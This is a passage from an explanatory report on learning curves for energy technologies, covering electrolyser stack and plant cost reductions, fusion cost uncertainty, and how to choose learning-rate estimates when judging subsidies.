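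Atouife and Jenkins use a learning rate of 20% in both cases. At that rate, halving the cost takes about three doublings of cumulative production, which requires much more new production when the starting stock is large. The table shows total spending on stacks and, where they report it, the capacity needed to bring the cost of Western PEM stacks down from $600 per kilowatt.

| Target | PEM learns only from PEM | PEM and alkaline learn together |
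| --- | --- | --- |
| $300 per kilowatt | $3 billion (9 GW) | $60 billion |
| $100 per kilowatt | $41 billion (287 GW) | $890 billion (6,180 GW) |

These totals include what buyers would have paid anyway. If hydrogen producers are willing to pay $300 per kilowatt, only about a fifth of the $3 billion is the extra cost of buying early.

The lower figures are not necessarily more realistic. The 20% rate is typical of mass-produced modular technologies, and a rate estimated for one way of counting experience may not hold for another. For example, Barwick and colleagues found a rate for each battery maker's own output that was far below the rates from industry-wide data. An analyst should therefore count experience the same way as the study that supplied the rate.

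The shared model also implies, oddly, that PEM stacks would get cheaper even if the world built only alkaline machines. Atouife and Jenkins think some know-how probably passes between the two designs, but not all of it.

The rest of the plant, including pumps, compressors, engineering and construction, makes up most of a project's cost, and much of this depends on local labour and permits. Atouife and Jenkins assume a learning rate of 10% for these costs. If the United States learns only from its own projects, it must build about 54 gigawatts, at a cost of $64 billion, to bring them down to $1,000 per kilowatt. If learning is global, the world must build about 189 gigawatts, at a cost of $224 billion, but the United States would benefit from projects elsewhere. An American subsidy would give the United States a lasting advantage in the first case but would mostly help other countries in the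 second.

The assumptions about the stack and the rest of the plant together change the projected cost of American hydrogen by up to $0.75 per kilogram, compared with a cost of about $1 for hydrogen from natural gas. Atouife and Jenkins recommend running several versions and matching them to the question. A shared global curve suits a study of free trade, while separate regional curves suit a study of export controls or local-content rules. Their calculations still attribute all cost reductions to deployment. If progress in other industries also lowers the cost of electrolysers, reaching a target takes less spending, but that spending also causes a smaller share of the decline.

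There is even less evidence for fusion power, since nobody has built a commercial fusion plant. Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*, report that the lack of deployment data and uncertainty about the size of the market leave learning rates poorly constrained. Their software combines uncertainty about learning, materials prices and technical maturity to produce a range of costs. A range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure, but this one depends on the analyst's untested assumptions about learning.

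### Which estimate to use

| Question | Suitable estimate |
| --- | --- |
| What will it cost if present growth continues? | A time trend or the observed slope, β |
| What will it cost if growth speeds up or slows down? | Several pairs of b and h that all fit the past |
| How much will a lasting increase in demand lower cost? | An exponent for all demand-driven progress |
| What will remain after a temporary subsidy? | The learning coefficient, b, and any research or plant that outlasts the subsidy |
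| Should a government fund research or buy the product? | Separate estimates for research and demand |

For the second question, the analyst can take the slope β and the growth rate g, try several values of h, and solve β = b + h/g for b. Setting h to zero gives the highest plausible b, unless regulation or input prices have been raising costs.

If there is no good study of a technology, evidence from other technologies can supply a middle value. In the wartime data, b was between half and two-thirds of the ordinary slope. In the engineering breakdown of solar panel costs, demand-driven progress accounted for about two-thirds of the slope. The two figures measure different things, and the solar figure relies on an assumption about who paid for useful research, so their similarity may be a coincidence. Half to two-thirds of the ordinary slope is a reasonable starting point for fast-growing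 manufactured products, but not for power plants or slow-growing industries.

For a technology with a slope of 0.32, this gives a b between about 0.16 and 0.21, with 0.32 as the upper limit. A lasting subsidy that doubles cumulative output would then lower cost by about 10–14%, or by 20% if experience causes the whole decline. The analyst should report this range separately from the forecast range, because combining them would obscure the subsidy's effect with fluctuations it doesn't cause.

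It is also useful to work backwards from the decision. If a subsidy pays a share s of the cost, the learning coefficient at which the savings just cover it is

b = s · (r + p) / g

In the opening example, with a 5% discount rate, a 20% subsidy requires b to be at least 0.13. Both models meet that threshold, so the decision doesn't require separating learning from outside progress any further. A 40% subsidy requires b to be at least 0.26, which only model A meets. If producers capture half of the savings, the thresholds double to 0.26 and 0.52, and neither model meets the one for the larger subsidy.

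The calculation assumes growth will continue at its present rate. If the analyst expects growth to slow, the required b is higher. The calculation also leaves out cleaner air and other benefits, which can justify a subsidy even when learning is weak. If the required b falls within the plausible range, better data on the cause of the cost decline could change the decision, and collecting it may be more useful than refining the forecast.
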